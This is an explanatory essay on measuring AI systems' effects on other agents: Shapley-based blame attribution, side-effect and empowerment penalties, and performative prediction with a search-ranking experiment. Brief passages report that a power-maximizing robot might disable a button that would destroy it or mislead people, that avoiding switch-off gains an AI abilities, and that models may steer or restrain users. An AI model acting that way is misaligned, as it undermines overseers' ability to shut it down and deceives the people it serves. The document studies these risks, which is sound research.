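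Y(E, E) − Y(C, C) = [Y(C, E) − Y(C, C)] + [Y(E, E) − Y(C, E)].

The first bracket is the effect through agents, because it changes only what the agents do later. In the second, the first action also changes the state.

In the sepsis example, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation in round 10, and the treatment failed. If she had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. Of that 0.82, 0.374 (45.6%) comes from how she and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54.4%) from the effect on the patient's condition.

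This split depends on which part the analyst changes first. Suppose the chance of survival is 0 with C, 0.2 if only the later actions change, 0.1 if only the state changes, and 0.8 if both change. The formula changes the actions first, so it attributes 0.2 to the agents and 0.6 to the state. An equally valid formula that changes the state first attributes 0.1 to the state and 0.7 to the agents. Each formula adds the 0.5 that arises only when both change to the share of the part it changes second.

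Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the agents' part among individuals. The rule adds the agents' responses one at a time, credits each agent with the change its response makes, and averages over all possible orders. Suppose the clinician's response alone would add 0.1, the AI's alone 0.2, and both together 0.5. The clinician adds 0.1 if she comes first and 0.3 if she comes second, so she gets the average, 0.2. The AI adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so it gets 0.3.

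The shares always add up to the joint effect, whereas separate agent-specific effects often don't. Across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed sepsis runs, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- An agent that adds nothing gets nothing.
- Agents that add the same amount get equal shares.
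- An agent's share depends only on what it adds, and never falls when it adds more.

The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The state's part needs a different rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues give each state a share based on how much knowing the chance events there would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis example, nearly all of the state's part goes to the patient's condition in round 13. These shares show which moments an analyst most needs to know about, but the rule can't divide the effect if nothing is left to chance.

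Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the results to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with the current version of the AI may be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient but not how the AI will respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues would blame her for 73.5% of the effect, leaving out the 26.5% that passes through the AI's later behaviour.

Another of their experiments shows a problem with using such shares to charge an AI. In a simulated delivery task, a language model gave instructions to two other agents. The researchers made one of them disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model then told it to deliver the object somewhere else. The language model's share of the effect was zero, because it couldn't act on the environment directly and the method credited the agent that carried out the delivery. If designers charged AIs by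 this rule, they would charge an AI that only gave orders nothing for what others did in response.

### A clinician who learns

Both methods assume that each agent's policy is a fixed function of the state. *Agent-Specific Effects* leaves human policies that change over time to future research. Neither method can therefore represent a clinician who comes to trust the AI over several months, unless the analyst includes her trust in the state.

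Suppose a doctor accepts an AI's advice with probability 0.8. On Monday the AI gives her bad advice, and she trusts it less, so the probability falls to 0.4. On Friday it gives her good advice about a different patient, who will recover with probability 0.9 if she accepts it and 0.5 if she doesn't. The patient's chance of recovery is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. It would have been 0.82 if her trust hadn't fallen, so Monday's advice lowered the Friday patient's chance of recovery by 0.16.

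If the state contains only the current patient's condition and the current recommendation, nothing connects Monday to Friday, so the measured effect is zero. If the state also contains her trust, her policy can be the fixed rule "accept with a probability equal to my trust", and the model gives the correct effect of 0.16, all of which passes through her. The analyst also has to know how trust rises and falls, which a fixed policy estimated from past decisions doesn't show.

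Putting learning into the state can also change what an effect is attributed to. On the fourth day, the robot's presence lowers the warehouse worker's probability of using the short aisle by 0.30. If the outcome is that probability, the decomposition attributes the whole effect to the state, because his habit depends on where the robot was and not on which way he walked that day. If the outcome is whether he walks through the aisle the next morning, the whole effect passes through his response. The analyst can therefore count the same learning as a change in the environment or as the worker's own response by measuring it a day later.

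### The search for a neutral rule

A rule for charging an AI would ideally distinguish between a driver who brakes for a taxi, a customer who accepts an AI's advice, and a man who breaks a vase at gunpoint. Agent-specific effects can't do this because they measure how much of the outcome depends on the person's response, so a threat can score the same as good advice.

A neutral rule could plausibly solve at least part of this problem. An AI's designers could test whether it would still take an action if people responded differently, much as Kenton and colleagues do to detect agents. The taxi would pull out even if nobody braked, but an AI that orders a man to break a vase would have no reason to give the order if he never obeyed. This test separates using people from merely affecting them, and it requires no opinion about what is good for them. Designers could also penalize an AI for saying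 things it has evidence are false. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports research with nearly 100,000 participants that measures deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking separately.

A rule might also be useful without being exact. Designers who want an AI to do only small things may not need a complete theory of human values, and could accept a rule that sometimes attributes too much of other agents' responses to the AI.

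But the test of purpose puts a doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking in the same group as a fraudster, since both speak to change what someone does. A ban on falsehoods doesn't cover threats, which can be sincere. The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask whether it leaves the other person worse off than before, and that needs a baseline too. Suppose an AI that supplies a shop says it will stop deliveries unless the owner signs a new contract. This is a threat if the AI owes her the deliveries and an offer if it doesn't. A record of states and actions can't settle which it is without a view of what people owe each other. And a rule that charges the AI for too much, to be safe, again gives it a reason to restrain people.

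A neutral rule looks plausible for separating ordinary reactions from deliberate influence, but not for separating persuasion from coercion. To separate persuasion from coercion, designers could give up neutrality and base the rule on human judgements. In related work, Tsirtsis's doctoral thesis models how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI that act in sequence, and tests the model on participants' judgements. Such a rule would still have to allow for learning, because people who have worked with an AI for years may expect different things of it, and blame it for different things, than people who meet it for the first time.

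## Measuring what others can still achieve

An analyst can avoid some disputes about who caused what by measuring what people can do instead of what they do. If an AI pushes a vase within a man's reach, he gains an option, and the AI receives no penalty when he breaks the vase. If the AI locks him out of the room, he loses options, and the AI receives a penalty whether or not he would have used them.

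### From the AI's options to other people's

Two of the deviation measures from the gridworld tests already work this way, but for the AI itself. Relative reachability starts from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ].

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get there, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The measure averages the losses over all states y, where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline:

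d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

With γ = 0.9, a state that was two steps away and is now four adds 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.15 to the sum. With γ = 1, it adds nothing, because the agent can still reach it.

Attainable utility uses n reward functions in place of states:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

Vᵢ(s) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect from s. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed this formula for designers who may have given an AI the wrong goal and want to correct it later. An AI that stays able to pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one. In the paper's gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated reward functions were enough. The formula counts gains as well as losses because an AI that avoids being switched off gains abilities.

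The future-task method, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2020, rewards the agent for being able to do something else once it has finished. Each possible later task i consists of reaching some goal state, and the agent receives an extra reward in proportion to

Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′).

F(i) is the probability of task i, and nᵢ and nᵢ′ are the numbers of steps needed to complete the task from the actual state and from the baseline state. Because the formula uses the larger number, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. If a person would have eaten the sushi anyway, nᵢ′ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi, so the agent gets no reward for saving it. In a deterministic environment, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

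In a test with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way, agents without the extra reward got both boxes permanently stuck, while agents with it left both movable. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. Agents using an approximate version got an average of 1.04 boxes stuck, compared with 3 for agents without the extra reward.

All three methods protect the AI's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about the last two. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't.

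An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* shows that a side-effect penalty based on an agent's own prospects can stop it from helping someone else. A person was stuck in a vat on the agent's shortest path. An agent with only its task reward smashed the vat to get past, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. Adding the penalty cut that rate to 0.3%, and adding a term for the person's situation raised it to 99.8%.

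For another agent j, the measure uses j's values instead:

D_j = V_j*(s′) − V_j*(s).

V_j*(s) is the most that j could obtain from s under any policy, so a positive D_j is a loss for j. This handles some of the cases that make it hard to hold an AI responsible for how other people respond. Ordering a man to do something at gunpoint lowers his best outcome, because he can no longer refuse and walk away unharmed. Good advice doesn't lower it, but unfortunately neither does a lie, since the best policy is to ignore the lie. Similarly, if an AI changes the code on a door and tells nobody, the best policy for a woman outside is to type the new code, so D_j is zero even though she doesn't know the code.

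### The worker's travel time

The warehouse example shows how the best value a person could achieve can differ from what he gets. Suppose the short aisle takes the worker 2 minutes when it is free and 6 when the robot is in it, while the long route always takes 4. He took the short aisle 80% of the time before the robot came, and that share gradually falls towards 20% while the robot is there.

| | Best possible time | Average time, short aisle 80% | Average time, short aisle 20% |
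|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Robot in the short aisle | 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The robot raises his best possible time from 2 minutes to 4, so D_j is 2 minutes. On the first day he still follows his old habit and loses 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2 minutes per trip. Once he has adapted, he loses 4.4 − 2.4 = 2.0 minutes. This second loss equals D_j only because, both before the robot's change and after he adapts, he takes the slower route 20% of the time and that route takes 2 minutes longer.

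When the robot leaves, his best possible time returns to 2 minutes and D_j falls to zero. But if he keeps his new habit, his trips average 3.6 minutes, so he loses 1.2 minutes on each. D_j leaves out this loss because it is defined as if people relearn instantly and without loss. If he makes one trip a day and unlearns half of the remaining habit each day, he loses 1.2 minutes on the first trip, 0.6 on the second, and so on, for a total of 2.4 minutes. If he never relearns, he loses 1.2 minutes per trip for as long as he works there.

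D_j uses the other agent's best policy in each world, so the analyst doesn't have to know how fast that agent learns, or choose between holding its policy fixed and letting it adapt. This makes D_j a reasonable measure of the robot's effect on the building, but a poor measure of its effect on the other agent.

### Leaving others' goals within reach

Klassen and colleagues apply the idea to planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions in advance. They distinguish two kinds of harm. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a policy side effect if the other agent's existing policy would have achieved the goal before but no longer does. A goal-preserving plan minimizes the weighted number of goals lost, and a policy-preserving plan does the same for policies. Preserving goals assumes that others can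 replan without difficulty, while preserving policies assumes that they won't replan at all. These assumptions resemble those behind the adapted-policy and fixed-policy counterfactuals, respectively.

One of their experiments has a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil, and the truck can clean at most three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The researchers compared four ways of planning the trip:

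- An ordinary plan caused 17 unrequested changes to the world and put all three goals out of reach.
- A plan that minimized the number of changes caused 13, but still put all three goals out of reach.
- A goal-preserving plan lost one goal. It took 38 seconds to compute, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan.
- A policy-preserving plan disrupted one of the animals' three planned routes, compared with all three under the ordinary plan.

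Changing less of the world therefore did not help the animals in this test. In another test, in which robots paint floor tiles, the plan with the fewest changes even made it impossible for another agent to achieve a goal that it could still have achieved under the ordinary plan. These problems are small and hand-built, and the size of the benefit varied a lot among them.

Both scores would be zero for the warehouse robot, since the worker can still get to the packing area and his usual policy still takes him there. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a variant could also count a goal that has become harder to reach. They assume that the other agents act only after the first agent has finished, so nobody adapts while the truck is driving.

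Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a learning agent a direct stake in how others fare. When it finishes in state s′, it receives its own reward, weighted by α₁, plus

γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′).

Each V is a guess at how much reward others will collect from s′, P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, and α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to others' reward. A more cautious version replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off.

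In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that could only be entered with a key, and there was only one key. The first agent learned, while the second followed a fixed rule and waited for the key if it was missing. Because the agents acted at the same time, the first received its own reward plus α₂ times the second's reward throughout.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
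|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight (α₂) to the second, it left with the key. Returning the key means a loss of 1 for the first agent but spares the second a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which only moved a loss of 8 from one to the other. Here a very small weight prevented nearly all the harm because returning the key took so little from the first agent.

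A large weight can lead the agent to restrain people. In another example, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through. An agent that weights the owner's losses by 10 counts each trespass as a loss of 200, so it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way round. The agent protects one person's prospects by removing another person's option, as a clingy AI would.

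The guesses V describe what others will get under policies they already have, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues state that the others aren't learning. With the robot in the aisle, a V based on the worker's old habit gives the full loss of 3.2 minutes. After the robot has left, the loss is zero again. This measure also misses the 1.2 minutes, because V assumes the same habit in both states.

### Control and imperfect choices

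A person may be able to reach a state without controlling whether she does. Suppose a lift has two buttons, but an AI assistant sends it to a random floor whichever one she presses. She still reaches each floor eventually, so undiscounted reachability hasn't changed. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about the state a few steps later. If she presses each button half the time, her empowerment is 1 bit when the buttons work and zero when they don't.

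Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to help one user while a bystander pursued its own goals, in 400 random layouts of a small grid with walls and boxes. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than it would have had with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, the rate was 96% if it tried to infer the user's goal and 27% if it tried to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with that goal.

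These rates depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped behind a box, and the assistant never moves it because doing so wouldn't help the user. This counts as a loss because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. There would be no loss if the baseline were a world without an assistant. Empowerment also doesn't account for which futures a person can bring about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could swap a dish of sushi for a vase and leave empowerment unchanged, even though a hungry person would be worse off.

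Yang and colleagues hold the bystander's policy fixed and leave bystanders who adapt to future work. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come closer to including them. For every goal g that a person might have, they calculate C_g, the discounted probability that she attains it. This probability depends on a model of how she would actually behave, including how she adapts to what the robot has done so far. Her power, in bits, is then

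I = log₂ Σ_g C_g².

The exponent can be any number above 1, but the paper argues for 2. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals she chooses has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she would succeed at each only half the time, she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

Because C_g depends on the person's likely behaviour, it can detect a habit that outlasts its cause. With a discount of 0.9 per minute, the best C_g for reaching the packing area is 0.81 both before the robot came and after it left, but with the worker's actual habits, C_g falls from 0.78 to 0.69. C_g can only detect this change if the state includes his habit and whoever computes it knows how the habit forms. D_j does not require that knowledge.

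Modelling people as imperfect also changes what counts as helping them. An extra option never lowers the value of the best one available, but a person who makes mistakes may choose worse when there are many options. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person who has six options and picks the one she intends with a probability of about 0.6 has 1.1 bits of power. With twenty options, the probability falls to 0.28 and her power to 0.65 bits.

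Heitzig and Potham want a robot to increase this kind of power, which goes further than penalizing a loss. They expect such a robot to ask for confirmation and keep its commitments, but also to disable a button that would destroy it, and perhaps to mislead people about each other when accurate beliefs would make them less successful. They support these expectations with proofs about small models and informal argument. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives algorithms that compute a metric of this kind, either exactly, by working backwards from the final states, or approximately.

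### Unknown goals and several learners

To calculate V_j*, an analyst has to know what j wants. If the worker takes the long route because he likes to talk to a colleague on the way, a measure based on minutes wrongly counts the extra time as a loss caused by the robot. Averaging over many possible goals avoids guessing, but it can understate a serious loss. If the robot makes one goal out of 1,000 impossible, an equal average falls by at most 0.001, even if that was the only goal he had. Weighting each goal, for instance by how likely he is to want it, can correct this, but the analyst then has to estimate the weights, and the AI may have changed what he wants.

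A single best value may not exist when several people adapt to each other. Suppose two workers share the warehouse, and the short aisle takes 2 minutes if one worker uses it but 6 if both do. The long route still takes 4. The first worker's best time is 2 minutes if the second takes the long route, and 4 if the second takes the short aisle. Both arrangements are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each worker picks a route at random and averages 4 minutes.

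A robot then blocks the short aisle, and both workers take 4 minutes. The first worker has lost 2 minutes if he would otherwise have had the aisle to himself, and nothing in the other two cases. As with the university lottery, knowing everything about the workers' goals and the building isn't enough to determine how much time he lost.

The analyst could instead compare each worker's time with the best he could have had if the other had stayed out of his way. By that measure each has lost 2 minutes, for a total of 4. But they could never both have had the short aisle to themselves, so together they have lost at most 2. To assign the loss to one of them, the analyst has to know who would have got into the habit of using the short aisle first, and that depends on how they learn.

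## Populations that respond to a predictive model

A bank that changes its scoring model can record how its loan applications change as a whole. It can't model how each of a million applicants learns, as an analyst might try to do for two warehouse workers. Researchers call prediction performative when it changes the behaviour of the people or things it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this idea the mathematical form that most later work uses.

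A prediction can cause the predicted outcome or prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably have to return, the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps her well. If we judge the models only by comparing their predictions with outcomes, the first looks accurate even though it contributed to a death, and the second looks wrong because it helped the patient.

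### The model and the data it produces

Let θ be the settings of a model, and D(θ) the distribution of data that a firm observes once people have responded to that model. Perdomo and colleagues call D the distribution map. It describes a population that has finished adapting, so comparing D(θ) with D(θ′) gives an adapted-policy counterfactual for everyone at once. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

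PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The firm can aim for either of two models:

- A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces. If the firm retrains on those data, it gets the same model back.
- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. To find it, the firm has to anticipate how people would respond to models it hasn't deployed.

Suppose a video service chooses how heavily to promote football, θ, and users watch an average of 1 + 0.25θ hours of football a week. For a user who watches z hours, promotion earns the service θz and costs it θ²/2, so the loss is −θz + θ²/2. If average viewing stayed at m hours, the best choice would be θ = m. The service starts with no promotion, finds that users watch 1 hour on average, and sets θ to 1. Users then watch 1.25 hours, so it sets θ to 1.25, then to 1.3125, and so on towards about 1.33, the stable model.

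A service that anticipates the response minimizes

PR(θ) = −θ(1 + 0.25θ) + θ²/2 = −θ + 0.25θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 2. Users watch 1 hour without promotion, 1.33 hours under the stable model and 1.5 under the optimal one. The model that takes their response into account therefore moves them by 0.5 hours instead of 0.33.

The stable service has no data that would lead it to θ = 2. While users watch 1.33 hours, its loss is −0.89, and switching to θ = 2 would raise the loss to −0.67. The loss would fall to −1 only after users responded. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use "learning" for fitting the current data and "steering" for moving people towards more favourable data. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. Retraining treats the latest response as fixed, while the optimal model exploits the way users respond, much as opponent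 shaping does with a single learner.

The optimal model, which anticipates how users respond, doesn't always move them further than the stable one. If promotion puts users off, so that they watch 1 − 0.25θ hours, the stable model lowers viewing by 0.2 hours and the optimal one by only 0.17. The result also depends on terms in the loss that don't affect the best θ on fixed data. For example, adding z²/2 to the service's loss turns it into half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2. When promotion raises viewing and the spread of viewing hours stays the same as users respond, this change lowers the optimal θ from 2 to 1.33, and the service no longer gains from steering users.

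A model can lower its squared error by steering people toward behavior that is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same can happen with a customer. Suppose a shop forecasts that she will buy with probability 0.5 + θ, and her actual probability responds to the forecast and becomes 0.7 + 0.25θ. The stable forecast is 0.77, which matches her actual probability. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 0.9, although she then buys with probability only 0.8. That forecast is off by 0.1, but the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.17 because an event with a probability of 0.8 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.77.

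### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough. The condition uses three numbers:

- ε limits the response. If the model changes by 1, the distribution of data moves by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to shift the data points on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the more sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting.
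- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change by 1.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. In the football example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance falls to a quarter each time, from 1.33 to 0.33 to 0.083. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. With ε = 1.25, the service would raise θ from 0 to 1, 2.25 and 3.81, and continue to raise it without limit.

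The convergence of retraining is little guide to what a firm would do if it anticipated the population's response. For a general ε, the stable θ is 1/(1 − ε), but the optimal one is 1/(1 − 2ε), which exists only if ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.6, retraining settles at θ = 2.5, while a service that anticipated the response would promote football as heavily as it could. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) finds the same boundary more generally. If ε is below γ/2β and the distribution map meets a further condition, performative risk has a single lowest point that a firm can find by gradual improvement. This can fail when ε is above γ/2β.

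If a population responds abruptly to a model's predictions, there may be no stable model. Suppose every driver takes a side road if an app's congestion forecast is below 0.5, and nobody takes it otherwise. Congestion is 1 when the road is full and 0 when it is empty. If the app is retrained after each result, it forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and is wrong every time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.5, which is still always off by 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the remedy to economists in the 1950s, who proved that some public forecast will come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

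Old data can help retraining settle, even though it can mislead an agent about what its opponent is doing now. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Suppose users watch 1 − 1.25θ hours when a service predicts θ. With ordinary retraining, θ goes from 1 to −0.25 to 1.31, and the swings keep growing. If the service instead averages the data from its last two models, the swings shrink and θ approaches 0.44.

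These results show what happens if a population responds with a given strength, but the strength of real responses is mostly unknown. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues wrote in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that they knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map in the real world. Each deployment reveals the response to only one model, and people may take years to respond. Researchers therefore usually add an assumed response to a real dataset. For example, the original paper's credit simulation starts from real borrowers' records and assumes that everyone adjusts features such as their number of open credit lines by the same formula.

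### Populations that remember

The distribution map assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first, and that the firm waits until they have finished responding. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, but loan applicants may need years. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021), each person's state depends on their previous state, as when an applicant takes months to build a credit history.

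*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) replaces the single response with a path. The distribution at time t, Qₜ, depends on both the current model and the previous distribution. In one simple version, a fraction λ of the population stays as it was and the rest responds:

Qₜ = λQₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)D(θₜ).

If λ is 0.5 and the video service permanently sets θ to 2, average viewing rises from 1 hour to 1.25, 1.375 and 1.44 hours over the first three periods, and approaches 1.5. The data keep changing even though the model doesn't, so an analyst who compares users before and after the first period finds only half of the eventual effect. The anticipating model also has a higher loss at first (−0.5 in the first period, compared with −0.67 for a service that sets θ to 1.33 from the start), and does better only from the third period.

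The usual definition of a long-run optimum requires the population to end up in the same place wherever it started, which excludes persistent effects. Suppose promoting football can give people a habit of watching it that remains after the promotion stops. Users of a service that once promoted football then watch 1.5 hours, while users of one that never did watch 1 hour, even though both services now run the same model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers this case because it lets the data depend on all earlier models in any way. However, stability concerns whether the firm has a reason to change its model, so a firm can reach it even after permanently changing its users' habits.

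The data can also change because different people are using the service. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), groups of users grow or shrink depending on how accurate the model is for them, while the data within each group stay the same. For example, if half of all users watch 1 hour and half watch 3, the average is 2 hours. If half of the heavy viewers leave because the recommendations don't suit them, the average falls to 1.67 hours, even though the remaining users watch as much as before.

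Existing users may also be a poor guide to future ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a firm can generalize from one group to the other when both respond to its predictions. In their worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. They find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

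### Several firms at once

A population often responds to several models at the same time. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, consider firms with the same loss that share a population equally, where each firm anticipates the response to its own model. Applied to the football example, with each service measuring its loss on all users, this gives:

| Number of services | θ at each service | Average hours of football |
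|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| Very many | 1.33 | 1.33 |

As the number of firms grows, each has less to gain from steering, and they approach the model that is stable for a single firm. If they collude, they choose the model that is optimal for a single firm, and viewing returns to 1.5 hours. Competition reduces the services' joint effect on viewing from 0.5 hours to 0.33. With 100 services, if one stopped promoting football, average viewing would fall by 0.003 hours, but if all of them stopped, it would fall by 0.33. An analyst who examined one service at a time would therefore conclude that none had a meaningful effect.

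Firms that retrain at the same time can also fail to settle, even when each would have settled alone. Suppose everyone uses two services, and each adds 0.6 times its own θ to the hours watched. Either service alone would settle at 2.5. Together they add 1.2 times θ, so if both start at 0, they move to 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and keep growing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work that finds conditions under which simultaneous retraining converges.

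### Performative power

Performative power is the largest average change in participants' behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = max_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of participants, z(u) describes what participant u does now, and z_f(u) describes what she would do if the firm switched to algorithm f. The analyst chooses which algorithms to consider, which behaviour to record and how to measure distance. (Strictly, P is the smallest number that no algorithm exceeds, in case there is no largest change.)

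Because the formula compares each person with herself, it picks up changes that don't appear in the overall distribution. If a recommender turned half of its football viewers into cooking viewers and an equal number of cooking viewers into football viewers, total viewing of each would stay the same, but P would be large.

The baseline is what people do under the current algorithm, including anything they have already learned from it. Suppose the video service can set θ anywhere from 0 to 2 and everyone responds equally. At θ = 1, it can move users by at most 0.25 hours in either direction. At θ = 2, it can move them by 0.5 hours by withdrawing all promotion. If users keep the habit when promotion ends, the service's power at θ = 2 is zero because it has already changed them as much as it can.

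A similar gap appears in Hardt and colleagues' model of competition. Two firms set a threshold that people must meet to be accepted, and people spend resources changing their features to meet it. When the services are perfect substitutes and neither firm will accept a loss, both firms have zero performative power. They still affect people, who spend resources to meet the threshold.

Calculating P exactly would require knowing the response to every available algorithm, but the effect of any one change gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues take this bound from a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who compared advertisements just above and just below the score needed for a higher position. Moving an advertisement from second place to first increased its clicks per display by 0.0048, or about 21% of the second-place average of 0.02326. To treat this effect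 as a lower bound on the search engine's power, Hardt and colleagues assume that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what another person clicks.

### An experiment on online search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a search engine's power without the company's cooperation. They built a Chrome extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension chose at random between the normal page and several altered ones. It could swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, but never added anything. Altering the page took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice.

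Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case knowing about the study affected behaviour. They also discarded searches where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

The top result received 43% of clicks on the normal Google page and 24% when it swapped places with the second result. The extension couldn't add a shopping box, so the researchers estimated the box's effect by comparing pages where they had hidden it with pages where they had left it in place.

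| Change | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Moves down one place | 44% |
| Moves down two places | More than half |
| Shopping box appears | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements appear | 44% |
| Shopping box appears and result moves down one place | 53% |
| Both appear and result moves down one place | 66% |

The last four figures come from searches where Google normally shows a shopping box. These made up only 3.2% of the total, or about 1,500 clicks across all the arrangements. The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people.

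On average, whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to stable, so a search engine that ranked results by clicks would tend to confirm whatever order it started with. However, Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did when moved there.

The altered pages imitate the conduct in the Google Shopping case. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own prominently. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The experiment took place years after the Commission's decision and uses the case as an illustration. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that 80% of a rival's incoming traffic comes from Google, and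 that the rival ranks first or second for 70% of that. They take 66% as the loss in first place and assume that the loss in second place is a fifth smaller, then apply the smaller figure to both. Google could then redirect

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

of the rival's traffic. Only the 66% comes from the experiment. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, and the other two numbers are assumptions.

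### What immediate clicks leave out

The search experiment measures how people with their current habits react to a page they didn't expect. The researchers assume that one altered page doesn't affect a person's later searches, and they kept the changes small partly to make this true. They note that a test on Bing in the Commission's investigation ended after a week because larger changes had made the results noticeably worse. The measured effect on clicks is therefore a fixed-policy effect. People click on the top result partly because they have learned to trust it, so if Google permanently put worse results first, they might learn to scroll down or use another search engine.

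Websites and advertisers learn too. A shop that falls to second place may buy advertisements, rewrite its pages to suit the ranking algorithm, or lower its prices. Advertisers may bid less for a position that brings them fewer customers. The long-run effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the immediate one. The loss of 19 percentage points could shrink to almost nothing if users learned to look further down the page, or grow to the full 43 if the shop went out of business. The definition of performative power allows an analyst to record behaviour a year after the change, but neither of these estimates includes such later data.

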